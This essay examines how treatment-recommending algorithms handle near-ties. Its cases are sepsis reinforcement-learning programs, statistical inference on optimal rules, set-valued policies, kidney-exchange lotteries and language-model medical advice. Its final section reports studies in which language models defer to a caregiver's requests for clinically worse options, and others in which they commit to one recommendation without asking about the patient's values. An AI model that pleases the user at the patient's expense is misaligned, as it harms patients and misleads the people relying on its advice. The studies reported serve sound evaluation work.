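Only six patients in her state had received the treatment the program recommended, and all six survived. The most common treatment there was about 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the patients who got it, 148 survived and 13 died, a survival rate of 92%. If both treatments really have that rate, all six patients would survive by luck 60% of the time. If doctors had tried four rare treatments with the same rate on six patients each, at least one would have a perfect record more than 97% of the time. A program that picks the highest estimate would nearly always choose a rare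 treatment over the common one, even though all five are equally good.

Luck of this kind favours high doses, because the treatments rarely given to stable patients tend to be the aggressive ones. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in the 100 states where doctors had most rarely given the recommended treatment, with an average of 6.4 cases per state behind the recommendations. The doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the program recommended a vasopressor in 87 and a large dose in 49.

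Too little data and near-ties can therefore both explain the advice, since estimation errors are largest for rare treatments. But six survivors are too few to show that the treatments were tied. Even if the aggressive treatment cut survival to 61%, all six patients would survive about one time in twenty. The advice might have been harmless or much worse than what the doctors did.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues found further signs that chance affects the recommendations. They trained a neural network on the records of 7,956 patients and changed one design choice at a time. The learned policy was sensitive to every change they tried, including the random numbers used to start training. These numbers contain no medical information, so the differences they cause can't reflect anything about the patients. Near-ties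 would make a policy this unstable, but so would training that sometimes settles on a worse solution. Their standard reward was the change in predicted 30-day mortality at each step, so the instability doesn't require a reward given only at the end.

The simulations also gave Ji and colleagues clearer evidence that the four-hour time steps were too coarse. Among training records that ended with discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% in the simulated courses. Doctors wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge. But the program recorded only the highest dose in each step, so a patient who needed the drug briefly and then recovered appeared to be discharged while still taking it.

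The researchers trace another error to the 20-step limit on each record. When a stay lasted longer, the data jumped from the last recorded step to the patient's eventual survival or death, as if the stay had ended there. Because the states didn't include elapsed time, the model placed these false endings at earlier steps too and predicted discharge much too soon. Discounting would have made this error matter more, because in the earlier example it made ending one step sooner worth as much as 0.45 percentage points of survival. A false prediction of early discharge could then have decided between treatments that tied on survival.

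### Sepsis systems up to 2026

Some researchers still reward survival alone. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) gave 100 points for survival and 0 otherwise, again with 25 treatments. Nearly all earlier studies had copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, so Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but only with one of their two training methods. Shorter steps should help a program respond to a sudden fall in blood pressure. But one hour at the wrong dose usually does less harm than four, so each decision matters less, the action gaps shrink, and error can reverse them more easily.

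Other systems add to the reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on a smooth measure of organ failure and lets the program choose any dose of fluid, vasopressor or oxygen within a continuous range. Two doses should therefore rarely earn exactly the same reward. But treatments that tie on survival are ranked by a short-term measurement, the kind Komorowski and colleagues warn about.

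*medR* (2026) designs its rewards with potential functions, which give each state a score Φ. In the standard form of this technique, the program receives the change in the score at every step. Ignoring discounting, a course through three states earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The score of the middle state cancels out. If every final state has a score of 0, all courses of treatment from the same starting state receive the same total, −Φ(s₀). The program gets useful feedback much earlier, which can reduce its errors, but two treatments that tied on survival are still tied.

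*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a language model to choose from the usual 25 treatments, aiming to stabilise patients in the short term and improve their long-term outcomes. Combining these aims can distinguish between treatments with equal survival, provided that someone decides how much weight to give stability. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws its objective from written accounts of patients' care. These could contain considerations that a record of survival leaves out, such as a family's wish to avoid aggressive treatment.

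The studies of the AI Clinician and its relatives from 2018 to 2022 tested treatment policies on old records or in simulations. In their first paper, Komorowski and colleagues had called for trials with real patients. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (August 2022) reported that the team was trying the program with clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit, to see how they used its advice and how far they trusted it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses a simulated trial, to study the choice of time steps. A simulation can reveal dangerous advice without putting anyone at risk, but it can't establish that two doses lead to equal survival, because the simulated patient's responses are determined by its designers or their data.

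Only patients' outcomes can settle that question. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* distinguishes systems that suggest hypotheses, those that advise a clinician and those that control a device, and argues that the required evidence should rise with how immediate and irreversible the action is. A doctor can ignore a strange dose on a screen, but a pump acting on the same recommendation may deliver the dose before anyone notices.

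## When the data cannot separate two treatments

Hospital records can make two treatments look tied when they aren't, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Randomised trials avoid this problem by leaving the choice of treatment to chance. Even so, researchers who analyse the same trial with different methods can recommend different treatments for the same patient.

### Twenty-two rules from the same trials

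*Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2023) compares 22 common methods for deciding which patients should get a treatment. Most estimate how much each patient would benefit and recommend the treatment if the estimate is above zero. The others search directly for the rule with the best average outcome.

The researchers applied every method to two large trials, using two thirds of the data to build the rules and the rest to test them. The International Stroke Trial had 19,435 patients, and the question was who should take aspirin after a stroke. A good outcome meant being alive and independent six months later. CRASH-3 tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with brain injuries, and a good outcome meant not dying of the injury.

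Depending on the method, the share of stroke patients recommended aspirin ranged from 11.4% to 89.8%. The rules at these two extremes must disagree about at least 78% of patients, yet an estimated 40.0% of patients would have a good outcome under the first and 39.9% under the second, a difference much smaller than the standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Even a single method gave inconsistent answers. An earlier team had used one of the 22 methods on this trial and found that 74% of patients would benefit from aspirin, whereas Bouvier and colleagues' version recommended it to 57%.

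In CRASH-3, one method recommended tranexamic acid to everyone and another recommended it to no one. The estimated shares of good outcomes were 81.9% and 80.2%, respectively. The difference of 1.7 points has a standard error of 1.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than four. The options are nearly tied only in the sense that the trial data can't separate them, since a true gain of 1.7 points would save 17 lives per thousand patients.

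To measure how far two rules agree, it isn't enough to count the patients for whom they give the same advice. Two rules that each recommend a drug to a random 90% of patients will agree about 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for those two rules. It would be 0.5 if they agreed on 91% of patients and 1 if they agreed on all of them. Bouvier and colleagues also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, a similar measure, and got similar results.

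Closely related methods agreed well. In the stroke trial, both measures ranged from 0.77 to 1 among a group of methods based on logistic regression. Methods based on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, also agreed fairly well with one another but less well with the regression methods. Agreement between unrelated methods was mostly low.

Most of the rules did no better than giving aspirin to the same share of patients at random, even though they appeared to have medical reasons behind them. Several random-forest rules favoured aspirin for patients from South America but not for those from the Middle East, South Asia or Oceania. Another rule advised against it for drowsy patients. A doctor who saw only one of these rules could easily mistake its pattern for a real difference in how patients respond to aspirin.

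Two closely related methods were an exception. Under their rules, an estimated 41.9% of stroke patients would have good outcomes, compared with 39.6% if everyone took aspirin. In CRASH-3 the figures were 85.9% and 81.9%. If these gains are real, the other methods missed an important benefit, and many of the disagreements were errors rather than ties. However, a personalised rule can beat giving everyone the same treatment only if some patients do better with one option and some with the other. Bouvier and colleagues found no significant evidence in either trial that the benefit varied between patients.

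The researchers suggest that the trials may have been too small, and that the more flexible methods mistook noise for differences between patients. They recommend comparing several methods, or using simpler models and deciding beforehand which characteristics might affect the benefit. Combining trials could also help detect small effects. But where a treatment has no effect, more data won't make the methods agree.

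### Why a zero effect is hard to analyse

If a treatment neither helps nor harms a group of patients, a rule that treats them is as good as one that doesn't. Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment*, explain that an estimated rule may never settle on whether to treat such a group, however much data there is. Statisticians call these situations "exceptional laws", a term from Robins (2004), in *Optimal Structural Nested Models for Optimal Sequential Decisions*. Luedtke and van der Laan note that such situations are common despite the name, because treatments often have no effect in some groups.

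A zero effect also makes it hard to estimate how good the best rule is. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* that this estimate is useful because it shows how much personalised treatment could gain over giving everyone the same treatment, before anyone pays to develop it.

Suppose two treatments both have a true survival rate of 80%, and a trial gives each to 400 similar patients. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If researchers take the higher estimate as the survival rate under the best treatment, they will get 81.1% on average. The reason is clearer if we write the higher of two numbers as

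max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

Errors in the first part cancel out on average. The second part can't be negative, so when the true difference is zero, any error in the estimated difference raises that part. Robins illustrated this problem with the absolute value of an average. If one treatment were 10 points better, errors would raise |a − b| about as often as they lowered it, and the bias would nearly disappear.

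The bias matters more when a study covers many groups of patients. Suppose there are 16 groups like this one, all the same size and each with two tied treatments. Averaging over the groups reduces the standard error from 2 points to 0.5, but the bias remains 1.1 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would contain the true survival rate only about 36% of the time. A hospital could conclude that personalised treatment saves one extra patient in a hundred when it saves no extra patients.

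Luedtke and van der Laan showed the problem in simulations with 1,000 patients. In one, a treatment raised the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 60% in a quarter of patients and had no effect in the rest. They calculated 95% intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. These intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, and only 65% of the time in another simulation where the treatments tied for many patients. When the treatment had some effect in every group, the bootstrap worked reasonably well.

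One remedy is to choose the rule with half the data and test it on the other half, but the resulting intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as those from Luedtke and van der Laan's method. They learn a rule from a first batch of patients and test it on the second, then learn a new rule from both batches and test it on the third, and so on. The final estimate is a weighted average of the test results. Each rule is tested only on patients whose data were not used to choose it, and most patients eventually contribute to a test. The intervals from this method contained the true value close to 95% of the time in all the simulations.

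This method requires fitting the models many times, which is slow with neural networks or very large datasets. Whitehouse and colleagues instead replace the maximum with an average that gives more weight to better treatments. If uᵢ is the expected outcome of treatment i, the average is

Σ uᵢe^(βuᵢ) / Σ e^(βuᵢ).

The weights have the same form as the probabilities that an entropy bonus produces. Standard corrections for estimation error rely on the formula's slope. At an exact tie, the weighted average has a single slope, unlike the maximum, and equals the treatments' common value. Another common smooth formula, (1/β) ln Σ e^(βuᵢ), overestimates the value of two tied treatments by (ln 2)/β, or 1.4 percentage points when β = 50. The new method still needs a suitable β, and it assumes that not too many patients have effects that are nearly but not exactly zero.

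*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for policies that make a series of decisions. As the paper's smoothing weakens, the uncertainty estimate approaches the one for a fixed policy that chooses among the tied actions with equal probability.

### Keeping every treatment that might be best

A doctor can have a reliable estimate of the best survival rate and still not know which of two tied treatments to give. According to *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017), software should recommend a single treatment only with strong evidence that the alternatives are worse, just as doctors wouldn't favour one treatment after a trial that found no significant difference.

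*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that follows this principle. For patients with given characteristics, the method estimates the average outcome under each treatment, with a lower and an upper confidence bound. It then keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Suppose the estimates for three treatments are as follows.

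| Treatment | Estimated survival | Lower bound | Upper bound | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 78% | 86% | Yes |
| B | 80% | 75% | 85% | Yes |
| C | 70% | 65% | 75% | No |

A has the highest lower bound, at 78%. B's upper bound is above 78% but C's isn't, so the program returns the set of A and B. If doctors had rarely used C and its bounds were as wide as 50% to 90%, the set would also include C. Treatments can therefore enter the set because they look good or because little is known about them.

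This would have changed the AI Clinician's advice for the patient recovering from heart surgery. All six patients given the recommended treatment survived, which gives a 95% interval for the survival rate of about 54% to 100%. The lower bound for the usual treatment is about 87%, so the method would return both treatments, and the doctor could keep to the usual one.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the set is likely to contain at least one of the best treatments. They construct the bounds so that each has a probability of α/2 of being on the wrong side of the true value. Call the treatment with the highest lower bound the benchmark. If its lower bound and the best treatment's upper bound are both correct, then

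benchmark's lower bound ≤ benchmark's true value ≤ best treatment's true value ≤ best treatment's upper bound.

The best treatment stays in the set if both bounds are correct. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most α, so with α = 0.1 the set contains the best treatment at least 90% of the time.

A set of all the available treatments also meets this guarantee, however bad some of them are. The guarantee requires accurate bounds, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that few methods provide them. They suggest using separate data to choose the benchmark, because picking the highest of several lower bounds favours those that happen to be too high. They also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

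Comparing separate bounds can also make the set larger than necessary. Suppose B's estimate were 75%, with bounds of 71% and 79%. B would stay in the set because 79% is above A's lower bound of 78%. But if these are independent 95% intervals, the 7-point difference between A and B has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a direct comparison would find A significantly better.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues believe they are the first to use set-valued policies to express uncertainty, though the idea of returning several treatments is older. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012) considers two outcomes that may favour different treatments, and returns both treatments if neither is clearly preferable. Tang, Modi and colleagues' sepsis program also returned sets, but its margin stayed the same however much data there was. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' method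 drops a slightly worse treatment once there is enough data to show the difference.

### Judging a set by the choices people make from it

The benefit of a set of treatments depends on which one the doctor picks. Old records can't show what doctors would have picked from a set they never saw, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues make assumptions about the choice. One is that doctors choose at random. Another is that they keep their old habits, but choose only among the treatments in the set.

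In the example with three treatments, a random choice between A and B gives an expected survival of 81%. If doctors used to give A to 20% of similar patients, B to 60% and C to 20%, the second measure assumes that they will now choose A 25% of the time and B 75%, which gives 80.5%. Tang and colleagues' stricter measure would use the expected survival for the worst treatment in the set, which is 80%.

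A simulation with four treatments shows how much the score can drop when a set includes too many treatments. Two treatments tied for best in about 64% of the simulated patients, and a third was best in the rest, so an ideal set would contain 1.64 treatments on average. Always choosing a best treatment would score about 2.36, and choosing at random would score about 0.91. The table shows the results for two ways of calculating the confidence bounds.

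| Source of the bounds | Average set size | Sets with all the best treatments | Score, random choice | Score, past habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.64 | 100% | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Linear model | 1.62 | 92% | 2.27 | 2.27 |

The best policy that recommended a single treatment scored 2.29. The forest's sets never left out a best treatment, but they included so many worse ones that choosing from them at random scored about a third lower. Random choices from the linear model's sets scored almost as well as the best single-treatment policy. In a second simulation with a more complicated pattern, however, the linear model's sets grew to an average of 2.08 treatments, when the ideal was 1.5. Random choices from them scored 1.91, compared with 2.52 for the best single-treatment policy.

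### Transfusions and hormone doses

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tried their methods on 32,480 records of accident victims. The decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion, and the objective was survival. They selected a version that used the confidence-bound method with a linear model. It returned both options for 15% of a further 6,679 patients and one option for the rest.

To estimate survival under such a policy, the researchers predict each patient's outcome, then correct the predictions using the outcomes of patients who received a treatment in their set. If 80% of similar patients received one, they multiply each correction by 1/0.8, or 1.25, to account for the other 20%. In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the estimated probabilities of receiving a treatment in the set are accurate.

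Estimated survival under every method was close to that under the doctors' own decisions. A policy that returned both options to everyone would match the doctors exactly, because the measure based on past habits would reproduce their choices. The selected policy usually returned one option, so its similar result suggests that narrowing the choice did little harm, but there is no sign that it saved lives.

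The other application was in-vitro fertilisation, in which doctors give hormones to make several eggs mature at once. The researchers had records of 18,538 treatment cycles and considered six dose levels. The objective was the number of follicles, the sacs in which eggs develop.

A different method starts with an existing algorithm that labels each patient with the dose it estimates to be best. For every dose, the program then calculates how far the predicted outcome falls short of the best predicted outcome among the other doses. It sets a maximum shortfall that 90% of the labelled doses meet. Suppose three doses have predicted yields of 12, 11.5 and 9 follicles. Their shortfalls are −0.5, 0.5 and 3, so a cutoff of 1 keeps the first two.

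Because the labels are estimates, the researchers can replace a share of them with random doses. This usually raises the cutoff and enlarges the sets. Under certain assumptions, enough randomness restores the guarantee that the set will usually contain a best dose, but nobody can calculate from the data how much is enough.

The researchers compared random shares of 60%, 30% and 0%. As the share fell, high doses dropped out of the sets while middle doses remained, which they consider consistent with recent evidence in favour of lower doses. Most patients still had several options. Choosing the lowest dose in the set instead of a random one reduced estradiol, a hormone linked to a dangerous overreaction of the ovaries, with the loss of only a few follicles. This is a good use of a near-tie, since the objective included the number of follicles but not the risk. But if doctors had given high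 doses to women they expected to respond poorly, for reasons not in the records, those doses would look less effective than they are.

### The case against returning a set

Two treatments can differ even when the difference isn't statistically significant. In CRASH-3, the best estimate was that tranexamic acid saved 17 patients in a thousand. If that estimate is right and doctors choose at random, 8 or 9 more patients in a thousand will die than if everyone gets the drug. A doctor who cares only about survival, and has no other information, should choose the treatment with the higher estimated survival, however wide the intervals are. A set of treatments is more useful than a single recommendation when the doctor knows something the data omit, or when the treatments differ in cost, side effects or anything else that matters to the patient.

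A large set can still protect patients from a poor model. In the first simulation, one weak algorithm scored only 1.08 when it recommended a single treatment. The method from the fertility study turned its recommendations into sets that contained an average of 3.45 of the four treatments. These sets scored 1.24 when treatments were chosen from them at random and 1.50 when the choice followed past habits.

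Doctors may also choose from the set arbitrarily. If the software always lists A first and doctors usually take the first item, the order of the list determines the choice, as it did for the van. Habits can be just as arbitrary if they reflect where a doctor trained or what the hospital stocks. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the result for random choices is a lower limit on the real result, but only if doctors do at least as well as chance for every kind of patient. That condition might not hold for a doctor who always prefers the most aggressive option.

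They acknowledge that the true value of a set depends on experts' final decisions, and they did not test their sets with clinicians. Past behaviour might not predict those decisions, since a doctor who sees a shortlist may choose differently from one who doesn't. Some other methods learn from people's choices as they make them, but these need live feedback, which old records can't provide.

Software could also show the range of likely outcomes under each treatment, which *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* proposes doing even when one treatment is significantly better on average. For example, most patients might end up with a health score between 20 and 90 after treatment A, and between 50 and 65 after treatment B. The doctor and patient could then see that A might lead to a much better or much worse result than B.

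## Why an arbitrary choice costs more in medicine than in a game

A patient can have a strong reason to prefer one of two treatments with the same average result if the other carries a risk of something she dreads. A Go player has no comparable reason to care which of two moves a program plays when both are certain to win, because under the rules a larger margin counts no more than a smaller one.

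No rule in medicine makes survival the only thing that counts. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* lists recovery, bodily function, keeping an organ and avoiding a stoma (an opening in the abdomen that drains waste into a bag) among patients' other priorities. Patients also rank these priorities differently. A survey summarised in epocrates' *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026) found patterns in people's tolerance of risk and their views on quality of life, but people varied enough that doctors still have to ask each patient. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* quotes a woman who would choose less invasive care because she has seen Alzheimer's disease impair her mother's life. Another respondent objected to prolonging a life only to ease a relative's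 guilt. Treatments that tie on survival can differ in all these respects, as well as in pain and cost.

A lost game also ends without further harm. AlphaGo's pointless threats against Lee Sedol hurt nobody, and the players went on to another game. In medicine, two treatments might each save 20 out of 1,000 very ill patients, while the other 980 spend their last days in comfort under one treatment and in pain under the other. The sepsis programs that scored only survival would have scored these treatments equally and could have chosen either.

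Games allow second attempts too. Tapson (2016) notes in *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* that AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Anyone who doubts one of its moves can set up the position again and try another. A doctor can't give a patient one dose, see the damage and start again with the other. A patient's recovery doesn't prove the choice was right either, because nobody sees what the other dose would have done.

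Patients and relatives expect reasons. According to *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, good communication in intensive care reduces families' distress, and empathy helps them trust the clinicians. A doctor who gave a dose because it came first on a program's list has no medical reason to offer the family. If the family learns this after a bad outcome, they may also doubt the doctor's well-founded advice.

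### Two doses and a thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients need a drug, and two doses give the same chance of survival. Serious side effects occur in 30% of patients on dose A and 5% on dose B. If the program tosses a fair coin for each patient, about 500 get each dose, and on average 150 + 25 = 175 have serious side effects. If it always picks the first dose on its list, the average is 300 when the list starts with A and 50 when it starts with B.

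Someone who doesn't know the order of the list would expect 175 cases from the fixed rule as well, since 300 and 50 seem equally likely. But the fixed rule gives every patient the same dose, so it produces either 300 cases or 50, while the coin nearly always produces between 150 and 200. A programmer who sorted the doses from highest to lowest might have added 250 cases without knowing it. With the coin, a hospital that records side effects would also soon notice about 150 cases on one dose and 25 on the other, whereas a hospital that always gives A has nothing to compare its 300 cases with.

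Ranking side effects second would bring the average down to 50 without causing any more deaths. That would be the best rule if B had no drawbacks, but suppose it requires ten extra days in hospital, and 200 of the patients would rather accept the risk and go home. If doctors ask patients which they prefer, 800 take B and 200 take A, and on average 40 + 60 = 100 have serious side effects. That is twice as many as under the fixed rule, but every patient gets the treatment they prefer. No single second objective can achieve this, because the patients disagree about what it should be. If the program returns both doses, doctors can at least ask.

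### Who gets the kidney

In kidney exchange, the tied options benefit different people. Many patients who need a kidney have a willing but medically incompatible donor, and an exchange lets these patient-donor pairs swap donors. The American waiting list had over 90,000 people in 2025, most of whom wait three to five years for a kidney from a deceased donor (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026, *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*). Surgeons perform all the operations in a swap at the same time so that nobody can back out, which usually limits a swap to two or three pairs.

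Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of a tie in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. One pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. Either swap gives two patients a kidney and leaves one type B patient without, so an objective that counts transplants scores the two swaps equally. The solver, the software that computes the exchange, returns only one of them, and Chang and colleagues complain that this leaves the decision to "the whims of solvers".

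Freedman and colleagues tried using public judgements instead. They asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics a kidney allocation policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given age as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 to 9).

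The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and decided which patient should get the only kidney. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the pairs that included that patient, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. The scores ranged from about 0.003 to 1.

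Freedman and colleagues' program solves each exchange twice. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then looks for the highest total score among the solutions that achieve that number. The scores therefore never reduce the number of transplants in that round. The researchers imposed this limit because they hadn't asked anyone whether, for instance, two high-scoring patients should come before three low-scoring ones.

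The researchers compared this program with an ordinary one in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary program matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, but the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 0.993 to 1, in the same order, so the size of the scores hardly mattered.

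A tie-breaker can therefore greatly change who gets a kidney without changing the total. This one may be unfair, since it would put an elderly heavy drinker at a disadvantage in tie after tie based on the judgments of 289 people recruited online. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and participants.

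### Lotteries among equally good exchanges

Other researchers prefer lotteries. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) argues that every patient left out will see a fixed plan as unfair, and studies lotteries that maximise the lowest chance of selection. An early lottery by Roth and colleagues, for swaps between two pairs, maximises the lowest chance, then the next lowest, and so on, without reducing the number of transplants.

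Drawing one of the best plans at random does not always give people equal chances. Suppose pair A can swap with pair 1 or 2, and pair B can swap with pair 2, 3 or 4. There are five ways to arrange two swaps. If each is equally likely, pairs 1 and 2 have a 60% chance of a transplant, while pairs 3 and 4 have 40%. If the organisers exclude the plan that combines A–1 with B–2 and draw evenly from the other four, pairs 1 to 4 each have a 50% chance.

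When three-way exchanges are possible, giving everyone an equal chance can reduce the number of transplants. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a pair can either swap with one other pair or join a three-way exchange with two different pairs. The three-way exchange gives more transplants, but always choosing it permanently excludes the remaining pair. Choosing each option half the time gives everyone at least a 50% chance of a transplant, but reduces the average number of transplants from 3 to 2.5. The options are not tied here, so someone has to decide whether the added fairness justifies losing half a transplant on average.

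Chang and colleagues show how to build a nearly optimal lottery by running an existing solver many times. They also simulated an exchange that patients join over time, and found that optimising for fairness can shorten waits. Shuffling the list of pairs before each run did about as well. An exchange whose staff worry about the influence of list order could start shuffling with almost no extra computation.

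Shuffling does not address every fairness concern. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) proposes balancing selection chances across groups of patients while accounting for how hard their antibodies make them to match. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) extends lotteries from ties to near-ties by also allowing plans slightly below the best. It notes that very few papers discuss how to choose fairly among equally good solutions to optimisation problems in general.

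### Where chance is defensible

A lottery makes sense for kidneys because patients with similar claims compete for the same organ. Patients don't compete for the two doses. If B has no drawbacks, giving a patient dose A helps nobody else, so a coin toss treats patients equally but exposes about half of them to a needless risk.

Doctors randomise treatments in trials when experts are uncertain which is better. A program that chooses randomly between two near-tied treatments resembles a trial in that respect, and might even be better than one that always gives the treatment with the slightly higher estimate. But patients normally consent to a trial, and researchers record side effects as well as deaths and can stop the trial if one treatment proves harmful. Without those arrangements, patients run the same risks, and the results may not help later patients.

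Arbitrary software should be judged against doctors, who also vary a lot in their choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 American physicians 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians favoured the same option. Some of that variation may be as arbitrary as list order. But a patient can ask a doctor for reasons or get a second opinion, whereas a program used in many hospitals may repeat the same choice in all of them.

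The harm from an arbitrary choice depends on what the objective omits and whether the people affected can make up the loss. Even in a game, if a tournament separates players with equal wins by their total margin, a program that needlessly gives up points could cost its owner prize money. In medicine, some arbitrary choices are harmless, such as which of two identical tablets a patient takes from a bottle. But programmers can add the tournament's published rule to the objective, while a hospital often learns what matters to a patient only by asking.

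### Language models that choose without asking

Doctors and patients now put such questions to language models. Chandak and colleagues also gave their 50 cases to 12 models, ten times each. One case was about whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option, although the explanations usually mentioned values on both sides.

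The models' choices were too consistent to be random noise. Rewording the ethically important sentences changed fewer than 9% of the recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again without changing anything. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%, so the models responded to the values, but most recommendations stayed the same. A consistent model, like a fixed list order, gives many patients the same answer, even if they would have chosen differently.

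Other studies found that models' recommendations changed from one run to the next. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six models about four hospital decisions, five times each. For a woman with a treated bleeding ulcer and a high risk of stroke, three models usually recommended restarting her blood thinner before she went home and three usually recommended waiting. Some models' answers split three to two, the most even split possible over five runs. None of the models pointed out that the cases were inherently uncertain, and they often didn't seek more information.

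Those prompts were only a few lines long, but short prompts alone don't make models inconsistent. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) used 60 ethical dilemmas with a median length of 18 words. Each model gave the same answer in all three runs for between 85% and 100% of the dilemmas. Mitsuyama's team set the temperature to 0, whereas Landon and colleagues used the ordinary web versions. Different models still disagreed in about a fifth of comparisons, so the advice a patient receives could depend on which model the hospital bought.

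In cancer care, a model's advice may vary because of errors as well as near-ties. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four models the same 107 cases of cancer in or near the liver and pancreas, four times each. The recommended type of treatment differed from the first answer in 12.8% of repeats for the most stable model and 30.2% for the least stable. Surgery and chemotherapy can lead to very different survival, so a changed recommendation doesn't show that the options were equally good.

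How a user describes a case can also determine whether a model commits to a recommendation. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three models on whether to treat or observe 67 patients with brain aneurysms. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, every model made a recommendation in every case. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases.

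Even a stated preference may have little effect. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) had four models rate their own recommendations in two cases from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Without a stated preference, one model averaged 3.5 and two others averaged 2.0. When the case included a statement of the patient's values, such as preferring quality of life to length of life, the models acknowledged it every time but changed their ratings by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. This was a small pilot, and a small change isn't necessarily wrong, since some preferences have little bearing on a particular decision. But it shows why a model's acknowledgement of a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected its advice.

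The person using the model is often not the patient. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied simulated conversations in which a caregiver kept requesting a clinically worse option. In a set of cases about older adults, the models asked what the patient wanted, or suggested finding out, in only 12.6% of the responses in which their advice first became inappropriate, and in only 17.5% of final responses when it had remained appropriate. Requests for the worse option swayed the models as much when they came from an adult child as when they came from the patient. These options weren't tied, but if a model defers to a caregiver even when the request is bad for the patient, it will probably also let the caregiver's preference decide between equally good options.

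Asking questions first takes time, but people seem willing to wait. In interviews reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), members of the public valued a health assistant that asked about their circumstances, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a further study, 130 people compared an assistant designed to ask such questions with the model it was built on. They preferred the one that asked, and even rated it more efficient.
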